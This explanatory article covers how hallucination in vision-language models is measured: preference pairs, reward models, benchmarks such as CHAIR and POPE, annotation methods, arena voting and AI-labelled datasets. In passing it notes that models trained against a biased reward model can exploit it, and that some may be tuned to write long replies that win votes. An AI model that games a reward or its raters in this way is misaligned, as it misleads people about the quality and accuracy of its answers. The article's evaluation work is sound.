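# Evaluating hallucination in vision-language models with preference datasets

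## What is measured, and what a preference dataset is

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and signs, and ask what is going on in a picture. The replies are fluent, but some describe things the picture does not show. Researchers want to know how often that happens, and which of two models gives better answers overall. Much of the evidence on both questions comes from comparisons in which a person or another AI model picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. A preference dataset is a collection of these choices.

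### How an image becomes a reply

*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, which has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). A projector converts the vectors into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then reads them along with the prompt and writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Gemma 3, a Google model from 2025, takes a picture of 896 by 896 pixels, cuts it into 4,096 squares, and averages the results in blocks of sixteen, so the language model receives only 256 vectors from the picture.

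Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) notes that text can become unreadable and small objects can disappear when a large or oblong image is resized to this fixed size, and it offers cropping as a remedy. The design has since become more flexible. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes budgets of 70 to 1,120 visual tokens per image and a 12-billion-parameter version with no separate encoder.

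Vision-language models hallucinate partly because they misread the image and partly because the language model has learned from text which words tend to go together. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a caption that put a fork next to a plate of broccoli, though the picture contained no fork. A second model, given only the preceding words and not the picture, also ranked "fork" as the most likely next word.

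### Hallucinations and other faults

A hallucination is a statement in the reply that the image contradicts or does not support. Another photograph in the same paper shows a woman talking on a cell phone, and one model's caption says she is "sitting on a bench" when there is plainly no bench. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes contradicted statements from unsupported ones. The photograph contradicts the claim about the bench. If the caption had said she was talking to her sister, the claim would be unsupported, because the photograph could neither confirm nor refute it.

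*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) also counts errors about the world as hallucination. It classes them under "factuality" and keeps "faithfulness" for agreement with the image. In its example of a factuality error, a model identifies a picture of the Louvre in Paris as the Egyptian pyramids. Anyone with the photograph can check whether it shows a bench, but checking the name of a landmark takes outside knowledge.

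Leaving a visible cell phone out of a caption does not make the caption false, and Rohrbach and colleagues point out that captions are summaries, which nobody expects to list everything. They also cite research in which visually impaired people differed over whether they wanted coverage or correctness, so how much an omission matters depends on the reader.

A reply can also be free of hallucinations but low in informativeness, meaning that it gives little useful content. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked several models where a photo was taken. One correctly answered that it was taken at an airport, but did not mention the city, although a slogan in the photo welcomes people to Houston, Texas. The reply would get a perfect score on any metric that counts only false statements.

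### What a preference pair contains

A preference dataset consists of preference pairs. Sun and colleagues write each pair as five fields: an image, a prompt, two replies, and an index that marks the preferred reply. For example, a record could be built from one of their test questions, about a parked motorcycle with nobody on it.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Image | A motorcycle parked at the side of a road, with no rider |
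| Prompt | What is the gender of the person riding the motorcycle? |
| Reply 0 | The person riding the motorcycle is a woman. |
| Reply 1 | No one is riding the motorcycle. |
| Preferred | 1 |

Reply 1 is the "chosen" reply and reply 0 is the "rejected" one; some papers call them "winning" and "losing". The label can come from a person, from an AI model, or from the way someone built the pair, for instance by inserting an error into a correct reply.

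The record doesn't include the reason for the choice or how much better the chosen reply is. The meaning of "better" therefore depends on the instructions. Sun and colleagues told their crowdworkers to pick the reply with fewer hallucinations, and to choose the more helpful reply only when neither had any. Another team could reverse that order and get different labels for the same replies.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

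A reward model is trained on preference pairs to give each reply a numerical score. Sun and colleagues built theirs from a vision-language model by replacing its word output with a single number, computed from the last token of the reply.

No pair contains a correct score to imitate, so training works on the difference between two scores. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952 and is also common in ranking sports teams. Write r_c for the score of the chosen reply and r_r for that of the rejected one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the probability that the chosen reply wins:

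P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r))

The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −ln P

If the model gives the chosen reply a score of 1.5 and the rejected reply 0.5, the difference is 1, P is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, P would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected reply's. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the difference is 1 − P, which is about 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, where the model has the order wrong. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on its parameters.

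The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. The loss also doesn't compare scores across images, because each comparison is between two replies to the same image and prompt. If a description of a kitchen scores 4 and a description of a street scores 2, the kitchen description doesn't necessarily have fewer errors.

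### Three uses of preference data

Developers most often use preference datasets for training. They can train a reward model on the data and then adjust a vision-language model until its replies score highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and applies the same logistic loss to the vision-language model itself. The score is then how much more probable a reply is under the current model than under its starting version. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods of both kinds.

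Preference pairs can also test a reward model or a judge, which is a model prompted to score replies or choose between them. The tester hides the labels and counts how often the model picks the reply marked as better. This share is the pairwise accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. The pairs must be ones the model has not trained on, because otherwise the test measures memory. Sun and colleagues held out 500 examples for this purpose, and their reward model reached 65%, close to the human labelers' own consistency of 69%.

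Finally, preferences can be used to rank models, which requires knowing which model wrote each reply. On Arena, a public site, people vote between two replies without knowing which models wrote them. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on the scale used in chess. In a June 2026 table of ratings for text conversations, Google DeepMind lists Claude Fable 5 at 1508 and Gemma 4 31B at 1451. This 57-point gap means that voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 58% of the time. The ratings measure overall appeal to voters, so a hallucination rate can't be calculated from them.

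### Measures that need no preferences

Researchers counted hallucinations before preference datasets for images existed, and they still use the older measures. These measures rely on photographs for which the correct answers are already known. Most come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object, such as "person", "dining table" and "dog".

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) is the measure that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. A program goes through a caption and picks out the words for COCO objects, using a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as "person". It takes care that "hot dog" does not count as "dog". Then it checks each object against the labels and against captions that people wrote for the same image. The second check is necessary because the label "dining table" does not cover a coffee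 table, which people also call a table. Two rates come out:

- mention level: false object mentions divided by all object mentions
- response level: captions with at least one false object divided by all captions

The caption with the invented bench mentions three objects (woman, cell phone, bench), and one of them is false, so its mention-level rate is 33%. The captioning models of 2018 included a false object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions for the standard test images.

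Vision-language models write at greater length, and Object HalBench adapts the method to detailed descriptions. In the version of Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, there are 300 COCO images and eight different prompts asking for a description. ChatGPT replaces the synonym list and extracts the objects from each reply, which they found more accurate than exact matching of words. Take four descriptions as an example:

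| Description | Object mentions | False mentions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 3 |

Two of the four descriptions contain a false object, so the response-level rate is 50%. Three of the 20 mentions are false, so the mention-level rate is 15%. Both are hallucination rates for the same text, so a "hallucination rate" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which one it is. At the end of 2023, Yu and colleagues measured a response-level rate of 63.0% and a mention-level rate of 29.5% for LLaVA, an early open model, and 13.6% and 7.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4V.

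The response-level rate itself has two versions, one computed over all descriptions and the other over only those that name at least one COCO object. If a fifth description named no COCO object, the first rate would fall to 40% while the second would stay at 50%. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (November 2026), which still uses Object HalBench, reports both.

These numbers depend on the wording of the prompt. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found a false object in 32.7% of LLaVA's captions when the prompt asked for "a short caption", and in 62.7% when it asked for "a brief description". The paper proposes a test that doesn't use captions, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). It consists of questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", and the correct answer to half of them is yes.

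POPE's difficulty depends on how the absent objects are chosen. The random version draws them by chance. The popular version takes the most frequent objects in the collection that are missing from the picture. For the adversarial version, Li and colleagues picked absent objects that often occur with the ones present; *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the example of asking about skis in a snowboard scene. Each version has 3,000 questions, six for each of 500 images. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a yes).

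In 2023 the best of the five models, InstructBLIP, had an F1 of 89.3 on the random version and 78.5 on the adversarial one. The lower adversarial score fits the example of the broccoli and the fork, since models tend to add what usually belongs in the scene. By October 2026 the research models in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) mostly scored between 82 and 92 on POPE, which leaves limited room to tell good models apart.

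Li and colleagues also argued that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Across four wordings of the request, LLaVA's mention-level CHAIR rate ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%, while its F1 on POPE stayed between 66.7 and 68.7. But LLaVA is a poor test of stability because it answered yes to at least 95% of the questions, and a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 66.7 under any wording.

### Why researchers wanted open-ended tests as well

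The case for testing with open-ended questions, which a model answers in free text, starts from a doubt about whether its yes/no answers predict what it will write. The evidence on this is mixed. Li and colleagues checked two models and found close agreement. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 objects, and its captions mentioned only five of those. It answered yes for 961 of the 1,034 objects that its captions did mention. But Sun and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), that yes/no answers sometimes disagreed with the same model's detailed description. Yu and colleagues concluded in *RLHF-V* that yes/no tests poorly reflect behaviour in long replies, where they saw far more hallucinations than in short ones.

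The stronger argument is that POPE and CHAIR cover only the presence of objects, and in practice only 80 kinds. A description that correctly mentions a dog but puts it on the wrong side of the sofa passes both tests. When annotators corrected the replies collected for *RLHF-V*, only 41% of the corrections concerned objects. The rest concerned positions, numbers, colours and other attributes, actions and so on.

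Both measures also fail to capture whether a reply answers the question. A model that describes every photograph as "an everyday scene" would have a CHAIR rate of zero. Sun and colleagues wrote MMHal-Bench partly to avoid yes/no questions. It has 96 free-answer questions, and GPT-4 grades the replies.

Free text, however, has no answer key, so someone has to read each reply and decide what is wrong with it. The replies in *RLHF-V* averaged 64 words and between two and three passages that needed correcting. Annotators often disagreed about which of two such replies was better, because it is hard to choose when each has its own mistakes.

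## Collecting human judgements: comparisons, corrections and votes

Researchers can ask annotators to choose between two replies, rewrite the false passages in a reply, or mark those passages without changing them. They can also have members of the public vote for the reply they prefer. These methods differ in cost and in how much researchers can learn about hallucination from the data.

### Choosing between two replies

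Sun and colleagues collected the LLaVA-RLHF data, a set of 10,000 preference pairs, for *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. Their own model wrote both replies in each pair, choosing words with some randomness so that the replies differed. Twenty-eight paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had passed a five-question test, labelled the pairs.

The instructions prioritise avoiding hallucinations over helpfulness, so a dull, accurate reply beats a detailed one with a single mistake. They are less clear about errors of general knowledge. They define hallucinations as inaccuracies "unsupported by the image content or real-world knowledge", but labellers had to choose the reply with fewer hallucinations "in terms of the given image". A labeller who noticed a wrong date for a correctly identified monument would have had to guess whether it counted.

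Sun and colleagues give the cost as $3,000 in their introduction and as $5,000, including trials, in an appendix, which is 30 to 50 cents a pair. The 28 labellers made an average of about 540 annotations each, or roughly 15,000 in total. This is more than the number of pairs, presumably because of trials and repeats. Half of the labellers made about 278 annotations or fewer, while one made 4,006, over a quarter of the total. Any habit of that person, such as favouring longer replies, would carry over into the dataset.

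The labellers' 69% agreement with each other gives an idea of how many labels might be wrong. Suppose that one reply in each pair really is better, that every labeller picks it with the same probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 69% implies that each label has a probability p of about 0.81 of being correct, so roughly one label in five would be wrong. A flawless reward model would then match the labels 81% of the time. The actual reward model matched 65%, which is close to the 69% agreement rate but further below the 81% limit. These figures are rough because some pairs are harder than others and labellers can make the same mistake. The 65% may also be slightly too high, since Sun and colleagues used the same 500 held-out pairs to decide when to stop training.

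Instructions can also introduce errors. Sun and colleagues gave the crowdworkers some solved examples, including one about how a cat benefits from its sleeping environment. Response 1 describes the cat on a black couch "with its front paws tucked under its chest". Response 2 describes how soft the couch is and how much cats like snug places. Response 1 is labelled as having fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation printed underneath, it contains a hallucination, because the paws are in front of the chest, while response 2 is both accurate and more helpful.

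The label is probably a mistake, since a diagram earlier in the paper shows the same two replies and marks the one about the soft couch as better. But the paper presents the example as one given to crowdworkers, and any who followed the label would have learned the opposite of the intended rule.

In another solved example, about a busy shopping street, both responses contain errors. According to the explanation, response 1 is wrong about an Apple store and parked vehicles, and response 2 is wrong about a man with an umbrella. Response 2 wins because it has fewer errors. The chosen response therefore contains a known hallucination, but a preference pair has no field to record it and shows only that the labeller thought the other response was worse.

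### Rewriting the false passages

For *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues had annotators correct replies instead of ranking them. They collected 1,400 prompts and generated replies with Muffin, a vision-language model built by some of the same researchers. Annotators then rewrote the false segments, an average of 2.65 per reply. Each preference pair has the corrected version as the chosen reply and the original as the rejected one.

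The argument for this method starts from a way of breaking down the difference between the two replies in a pair, which Yu and colleagues call Y:

Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n

- Y_p is the behaviour that people truly prefer, such as being accurate and helpful.
- Y_s is shallow bias, meaning features that happen to go with winning in this dataset but that people are not judging, such as a word that turns up more often in the chosen replies.
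- Y_n is noise from wording, since there are many ways to express the same thing.

A reward model should learn only Y_p. If it learns Y_s, it gives high scores for the wrong reasons, and a model trained against it can exploit that. Y_n does not bias the scores, but the more of it there is, the more pairs the reward model needs to learn Y_p.

In an invented example, a street photograph includes a clock showing ten past nine. A model's first reply reads, "A red bus is passing a clock tower at ten past three, and two people are waiting at the kerb." Its second reads, "This lively street scene features a clock showing ten past nine, a bus and several pedestrians." A labeller picks the second because it has the time right. But the replies also differ in tone, sentence structure and how they describe the people, and the label does not record which difference led to the choice.

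An annotator who corrects the first reply changes "three" to "nine" and leaves the rest alone. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the original and corrected replies, so features they share cannot help a model to tell them apart. Most of the wording noise and shallow bias therefore cancels out, leaving the change that the annotator meant to make.

Nobody can measure the three terms separately, so the equation is an argument for correction but doesn't prove that correction works. Some bias can also remain after correction. If annotators delete doubtful statements more often than they replace them, the chosen replies will be shorter, and a model may learn to favour shorter replies.

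In a training experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced their corrections with 2,200 comparisons from the LLaVA-RLHF data and measured how often the resulting models hallucinated. A model trained on only 200 corrected replies hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many comparisons. Their training method puts extra weight on the corrected words, but this explains little of the advantage. With the full set of corrections, the hallucination rate was 55.5% with the extra weight and 57.5% with ordinary direct preference optimization.

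A larger doubt is that the experiment favoured the corrections, because they repaired mistakes made by Muffin, the model being trained, whereas the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons concern replies from a different model. Muffin's hallucination rate fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, and about half of that drop came from additional training on ordinary questions about images. When Yu and colleagues applied their data and method to LLaVA, its rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. The experiment therefore supports correction, but it does not show that one corrected reply is worth ten comparisons in general.

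Annotators also need to know more to correct a reply, because they have to supply the right answer. Someone may doubt that a painting is by Monet without being able to name the painter. Corrections provide a lot of information about false statements but very little about omissions, since a reply that is accurate but nearly empty contains nothing to correct and so produces no pair.

### Marking errors without fixing them

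Annotators can skip the rewriting and simply mark which words are wrong. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, did this for 16,000 image descriptions and called the result M-HalDetect. They took 4,000 COCO photographs and had InstructBLIP describe each one four times. Ten annotators, who had to score at least 85% in a training course, sorted passages of each description into four categories:

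| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accurate | The objects are in the image, and what the text states about them is right |
| Inaccurate | An object is missing from the image, a description of it is wrong, or an interpretation is implausible |
| Analysis | Interpretation or opinion that the image can neither confirm nor refute |
| Unsure | A last resort for passages that fit none of the others |

The "analysis" category is useful because image descriptions often end with remarks about the mood of the scene. Gunjal and colleagues tried merging these remarks with the accurate statements, but a reward model trained on the merged data tended to give the remarks very high scores. Selecting replies by those scores would have favoured subjective comment over description, so they kept the categories separate.

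To save effort, annotators could leave a few words unmarked, and these count as accurate. This is harmless for phrases like "The image features", but an error the annotator overlooked also counts as accurate, so any hallucination rate calculated from the labels will be somewhat too low.

M-HalDetect contains no preference pairs, but each image has four labelled descriptions written for the same prompt, so researchers can create pairs by ranking the descriptions on their share of inaccurate words. These pairs would include a record of which words were wrong, which a comparison alone lacks.

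### Word-level and response-level rates

Marking individual words allows a finer hallucination rate than counting object mentions. Gunjal and colleagues divide the number of inaccurate words by the number of words outside the analysis passages. If a 60-word description has 6 inaccurate words and 20 words of analysis, the rate is 6 divided by 40, or 15%. Including the analysis would lower the rate to 10%, and a model could lower it further by adding more remarks about the mood.

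The response-level rate, the share of replies with at least one hallucination, can rank models differently. Suppose that two models each write four replies of 60 words, with no analysis in them:

| | Inaccurate words in each reply | Word-level rate | Response-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5% | 100% |
| Model B | 24, 0, 0, 0 | 10% | 25% |

Model A has half the word-level hallucination rate of model B but four times its response-level rate. Which model is better depends on the use. Someone who publishes captions without checking them would prefer model B, while an editor who checks every caption might have less to fix with model A.

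The response-level rate also rises with length. If every sentence has a 10% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, 27% of three-sentence replies and 65% of ten-sentence replies will contain at least one. The word-level rate would be the same for both.

Gunjal and colleagues had people mark inaccuracies in three models' new descriptions of 50 images. About 29% of InstructBLIP's words were inaccurate, compared with 20% for LLaVA and 52% for mPLUG-Owl. Yu and colleagues instead measured the share of replies containing hallucinations, and InstructBLIP did better than LLaVA, at 63.7% against 80.8%. The two teams used different prompts and possibly different versions of LLaVA, so the difference in measures may not be the only reason for the reversal.

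### How often people found errors in 2023

Yu and colleagues took their response-level figures from a test they call MHumanEval. Of its 146 prompts, 50 come from Object HalBench and ask for long descriptions. The other 96 are the MMHal-Bench questions, most of which need only a short answer. Annotators mark the hallucinated segments in each reply and note the type of each error.

In an evaluation at the end of 2023, GPT-4V, then the strongest model available, hallucinated in 67 of 146 replies (45.9%). With so few prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

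Sun and colleagues wrote the MMHal-Bench questions, which make up two-thirds of the test, so that an early version of LLaVA would get them wrong. Some ask for details about things that are not in the picture, such as the rider of the parked motorcycle. The figure therefore does not mean that GPT-4V made mistakes in nearly half of its ordinary conversations.

Yu and colleagues ran the same models through Object HalBench, where a program checks only for 80 kinds of object. The response-level rates are very different:

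| Model | Object HalBench (automatic) | MHumanEval (people) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% |
| RLHF-V | 12.2% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 25.9% | 63.7% |
| LRV | 32.3% | 82.9% |

People predictably found more errors, since they looked for every kind and had harder questions to work with. The change in the models' order is more informative. LRV, whose developers tried to reduce hallucination by limiting the length of its replies, does better than LLaVA 1.5 on the automatic test but much worse in the human evaluation. InstructBLIP also loses its large lead over LLaVA 1.5. A ranking based only on the automatic test would have misled anyone who cared about errors in general.

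Marking segments also shows how errors cluster. Yu and colleagues sorted the replies that contained hallucinations by how many each had. The worst 46% of these replies contained three-quarters of all hallucinations for GPT-4V, compared with the worst 65% for RLHF-V. GPT-4V's errors were thus more like those of model B in the example above, with many in relatively few replies.

### Votes from the public

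Corrections and markings need trained annotators, which limits these datasets to thousands of replies. Public voting sites instead collect judgements from people who use the models for free. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where people upload an image and chat about it with two unnamed models at once. They can vote for either reply, call it a tie, or mark both as bad, and they can add a reason. The site reveals the models' names after the vote.

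In 102 days the site collected 8,076 votes: 2,932 for the left reply, 2,839 for the right, 979 ties and 1,326 for "both bad". Voters named no winner in 29% of cases. The large number of "both bad" votes shows a general weakness of comparisons, because if voters had been forced to choose between two bad replies, the resulting pairs would have looked just like those with a good winner.

Voters also choose the questions, so the prompts are realistic, but no two models face the same set, and the mix depends on who visits. In *VisionArena* (2024), Chou, Dunlap and colleagues studied 30,000 votes on images from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They think most of the users work in science and technology, and they list medical images and help for people with impaired sight among the poorly represented uses.

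### How votes become a ranking

A model's share of wins would be an unfair measure, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Ratings take the opponent into account. On the Elo scale, the probability that model i beats model j depends on the gap between their ratings R_i and R_j:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again in different units: a difference of 1 between two reward scores corresponds to about 174 rating points.

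The chess method updates the ratings after every vote:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − P)

The result counts as 1 if the model wins, 0 if it loses and 0.5 if the voter calls a tie. K controls how much each vote changes the ratings. With K at 32, a model rated 1000 that beats one rated 1200 gains 24 points, because its chance of winning was only 24%. If the higher-rated model wins, it gains 8. The final ratings depend on the order in which the votes arrive, even though the models do not change between votes. Lu et al. and Chou et al. therefore fit all the votes at once, choosing the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

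The formula does not account for ties, so Lu and colleagues count every vote twice and then treat half of the ties as wins for the left model and half as wins for the right. Suppose model A wins six battles against model B, loses two and ties two. After doubling, A has 14 wins and B has 6, which puts A ahead by 147 points. Without the ties, A would have won six out of eight and the gap would be 191 points, so counting ties brings the ratings closer together, as it should.

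To find out how certain the ratings are, Chou and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the votes and recorded how much each rating varied. Public leaderboards print such margins of error next to the ratings, and readers should check them before treating first place as meaningful.

In June 2024, the first Arena ranking for conversations about images compared nine models using 17,429 votes (LMSYS, 2024). By 13 March 2026, the ranking listed 102 models and 694,202 votes (Arena, 2026). A Google model led with 1288 ± 8 points, followed by another Google model with 1279 ± 10. With a 9-point gap, voters should prefer the leader 51% of the time, and Arena gave the leader's possible rank as first to fourth. The top model was 405 points ahead of the bottom one, so voters should prefer it 91% of the time. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records the addition of Claude Opus 5.5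 and GPT-6 Sol in October.

### Whether voters check the image or reward style

Voters can easily notice some hallucinations. They usually upload the picture themselves, so they can see at a glance if a reply mentions a dog that is not there. In one *WildVision* example, an English word is printed on a picture of cooked fish, and the reason given with the vote is that both models read it correctly. But many people use these sites to identify a painting or solve a homework problem, and they may be asking because they do not know the answer.

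Both teams compared users' judgements with experts'. Lu and colleagues found 72.5% agreement between users and two experts on 100 samples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the 69% agreement in the LLaVA-RLHF data refers to an evenly split choice between two options, its kappa is about 0.38. Excluding ties, Chou and colleagues found that users agreed with experts in 72% of battles and that experts agreed with each other in 77%. With ties included, the figures fell to 56% and 59%.

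A user's vote therefore predicts an expert's vote almost as well as another expert's vote does. This shows that the votes are not random, but it is weak evidence that voters favour accurate replies. Chou and colleagues asked their experts, who were doctoral students, to choose the reply they preferred. The agreement would be just as high if users and experts both preferred long, well-formatted text.

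Chou and colleagues tested for such a taste directly by adding style to the rating formula. Their model predicts each vote from the strengths of the two models, β_L for the left and β_R for the right, and from the difference in style between the two replies, z:

P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_L − β_R + γz))

The coefficient γ measures how strongly a feature of style affects the vote. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.27 over all prompts. The coefficient was 0.46 for captioning and between 0.17 and 0.20 for naming things in the image, homework, coding and diagrams. If two models are equally strong, a coefficient of 0.46 means that a one-unit advantage on the paper's normalised length scale raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 61%. Bold text and lists had much smaller effects.

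When Chou and colleagues removed the effect of reply length and formatting, the rankings changed most for captioning, humour and Vietnamese prompts. InternVL2 and Reka Flash, which write unusually long replies, dropped in most categories, and Claude 3 Haiku rose. The researchers suspect that some developers may have trained their models to write the kind of reply that wins votes.

Voters may still be taking the image into account. In captioning, they marked both replies as bad in only 11% of battles, compared with 31% for homework. Chou and colleagues suggest that captions are usually right about the main subject, so people choose between two acceptable ones by style. That would explain the pattern, but it could also arise if voters read captions less carefully because they look plausible. Only a test with known errors in the replies could distinguish between the two explanations.

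Some influences on votes have nothing to do with the replies. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. It found that voters in these battles favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings, as Chou and colleagues did with style. The older votes from *WildVision* show no clear preference for either side, since 50.8% of those with a winner went to the left.

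Correcting for position is uncontroversial, because the side of the screen has no bearing on quality. Correcting for length is harder, because a longer caption may be padded or may describe more of the picture, and the correction removes any advantage gained from either. It also does nothing about a short, confidently stated mistake that the voter failed to notice. Chou and colleagues describe the votes as a measure of human preference, to use alongside tests of factual accuracy.

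## Producing preference pairs with AI models

An AI model can label replies for a fraction of what human annotators cost, so researchers have used AI to build much larger datasets. The model can rate whole replies, check a reply one claim at a time, or write one of the two replies by adding or removing errors. Each method tends to introduce a different kind of mistake into the data.

### Rating whole replies

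Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, collected 82,400 prompts about 67,000 images, including everyday photographs, documents and medical scans. For each prompt they drew at least four models at random from a pool of 12 and had each one write a reply. GPT-4V received the image, the prompt and four replies together, and rated every reply from 1 to 5 on three aspects:

- helpfulness: whether the reply is relevant and helps the user understand the image
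- visual faithfulness: whether it agrees with the image
- ethical considerations: whether it avoids offensive, biased or harmful content

They then averaged the three ratings, compared the replies to each prompt in pairs, and labelled the one with the higher average as chosen. They discarded ties. The dataset has 399,400 pairs, almost five per prompt. The ratings cost about 0.4 cents per prompt, or roughly $330 in total, whereas the 10,000 human-labelled pairs of LLaVA-RLHF cost at least $3,000.

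Averaging can hide a hallucination. Suppose GPT-4V gives these ratings:

| | Helpfulness | Visual faithfulness | Ethics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.33 |
| Reply B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.00 |

Reply A becomes the chosen reply even though GPT-4V rated it less faithful to the image. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to predict overall quality, which only partly reflects hallucination. Li and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may not be the best way to combine the ratings.

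The faithfulness ratings may not be independent of the helpfulness ratings. The two have very similar distributions, and Li and colleagues suspect that a reply that seems helpful also gets a better faithfulness rating. Some similarity is expected, though, because a false answer is usually unhelpful too.

Li and colleagues compared GPT-4V with people by having volunteers judge the overall quality of 200 randomly chosen pairs. GPT-4V agreed with the volunteers 76% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. Under the same assumptions as for the LLaVA-RLHF labels, 76% agreement means that about 14% of labels are wrong, compared with 19% for LLaVA-RLHF. But the volunteers judged overall quality, so the test doesn't measure how often GPT-4V detects a hallucination. In some of the disagreements, GPT-4V had misread the image. Li and colleagues also warn that it may favour long but inaccurate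 replies.

To check whether a simple rule could replace GPT-4V's ratings, the researchers trained Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model, on pairs labelled in different ways. Its score on the perception part of MME, a general benchmark, rose from 1439 to 1540 with labels based on GPT-4V's ratings. It fell to 1334 when the longest reply was always preferred, and to 1210 when GPT-4V's own reply was always preferred. The ratings therefore reflect more than a preference for long replies or for GPT-4V's writing. They could still favour GPT-4V, which was one of the 12 models rated and gave its own replies an average of 4.70, against 3.95 for the runner-up. But GPT-4V was also the strongest model in the pool, so the gap alone can't show whether its ratings were biased.

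Another comparison suggests that these labels contain less information about hallucination than human corrections do. Li and colleagues trained one model on the 1,400 corrections from *RLHF-V* and another on 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback. The corrections reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered two scores for general ability. The VLFeedback pairs improved general ability but barely changed the hallucination score.

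### Checking one claim at a time

A long reply usually mixes true and false statements, which makes it hard to rate as a whole. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, divide the work into small questions that a weaker, openly available model can answer:

1. A vision-language model writes several replies to the same prompt. The settings stay the same and only the random seed changes, so the replies have a similar style.
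2. A language model splits each reply into claims, leaving out opinions.
3. It turns each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. A vision-language model, the labeller, answers each question about the image. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as rejected.
5. The reply with fewer rejected claims becomes the chosen one. Replies with equal numbers form no pair, and each prompt contributes at most two pairs.

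Step 5 counts the rejected claims, but it could also use their share of all claims. The two rules can disagree:

| | Claims | Rejected | Accepted | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 12 | 2 | 10 | 16.7% |
| Reply B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25.0% |

Reply B has fewer rejected claims than reply A, one against two. Reply A has a lower percentage of rejected claims and more than three times as many accepted ones. B suits someone who wants as few false statements as possible, while someone who wants a detailed description might prefer A.

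According to the supplement to *RLAIF-V*, pairs built by count agreed with people 96.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for pairs built by percentage. Models trained on the pairs built by count also hallucinated less often on MHumanEval, in 41.8% of their replies versus 53.4% for those trained on the other pairs.

"Agreement" here only requires people to find the chosen reply at least as good as the rejected one, so ties count in the method's favour. VLFeedback's pairs reach 92.3% on this measure, so the 96.7% can't be compared with the 76% that Li and colleagues reported. The sample may also have been small. The two figures for RLAIF-V match 29 and 25 out of 30, and if there were 30 pairs, they differ by only four pairs.

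Splitting replies into claims greatly improved agreement. When Yu and colleagues asked the same labeller to score whole replies, agreement was 66.7%. A smaller labeller that scored each claim separately reached 90.0%.

A later experiment helps to explain why a model that hallucinates can still be a useful labeller. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA 1.5 describe 500 COCO images. For each object it invented, they asked the same model whether the object was in the image and deleted it from the description if the answer was no. The mention-level hallucination rate fell from 14.3% to 9.3%, and the response-level rate from 49.0% to 36.0%.

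The mention-level figures imply that the model rejected about four in ten of the false objects it had mentioned. It confirmed the rest, and a labeller prone to the same errors would have accepted those claims. Chen and colleagues asked only about false objects, so the experiment does not measure how many true ones the model would have rejected.

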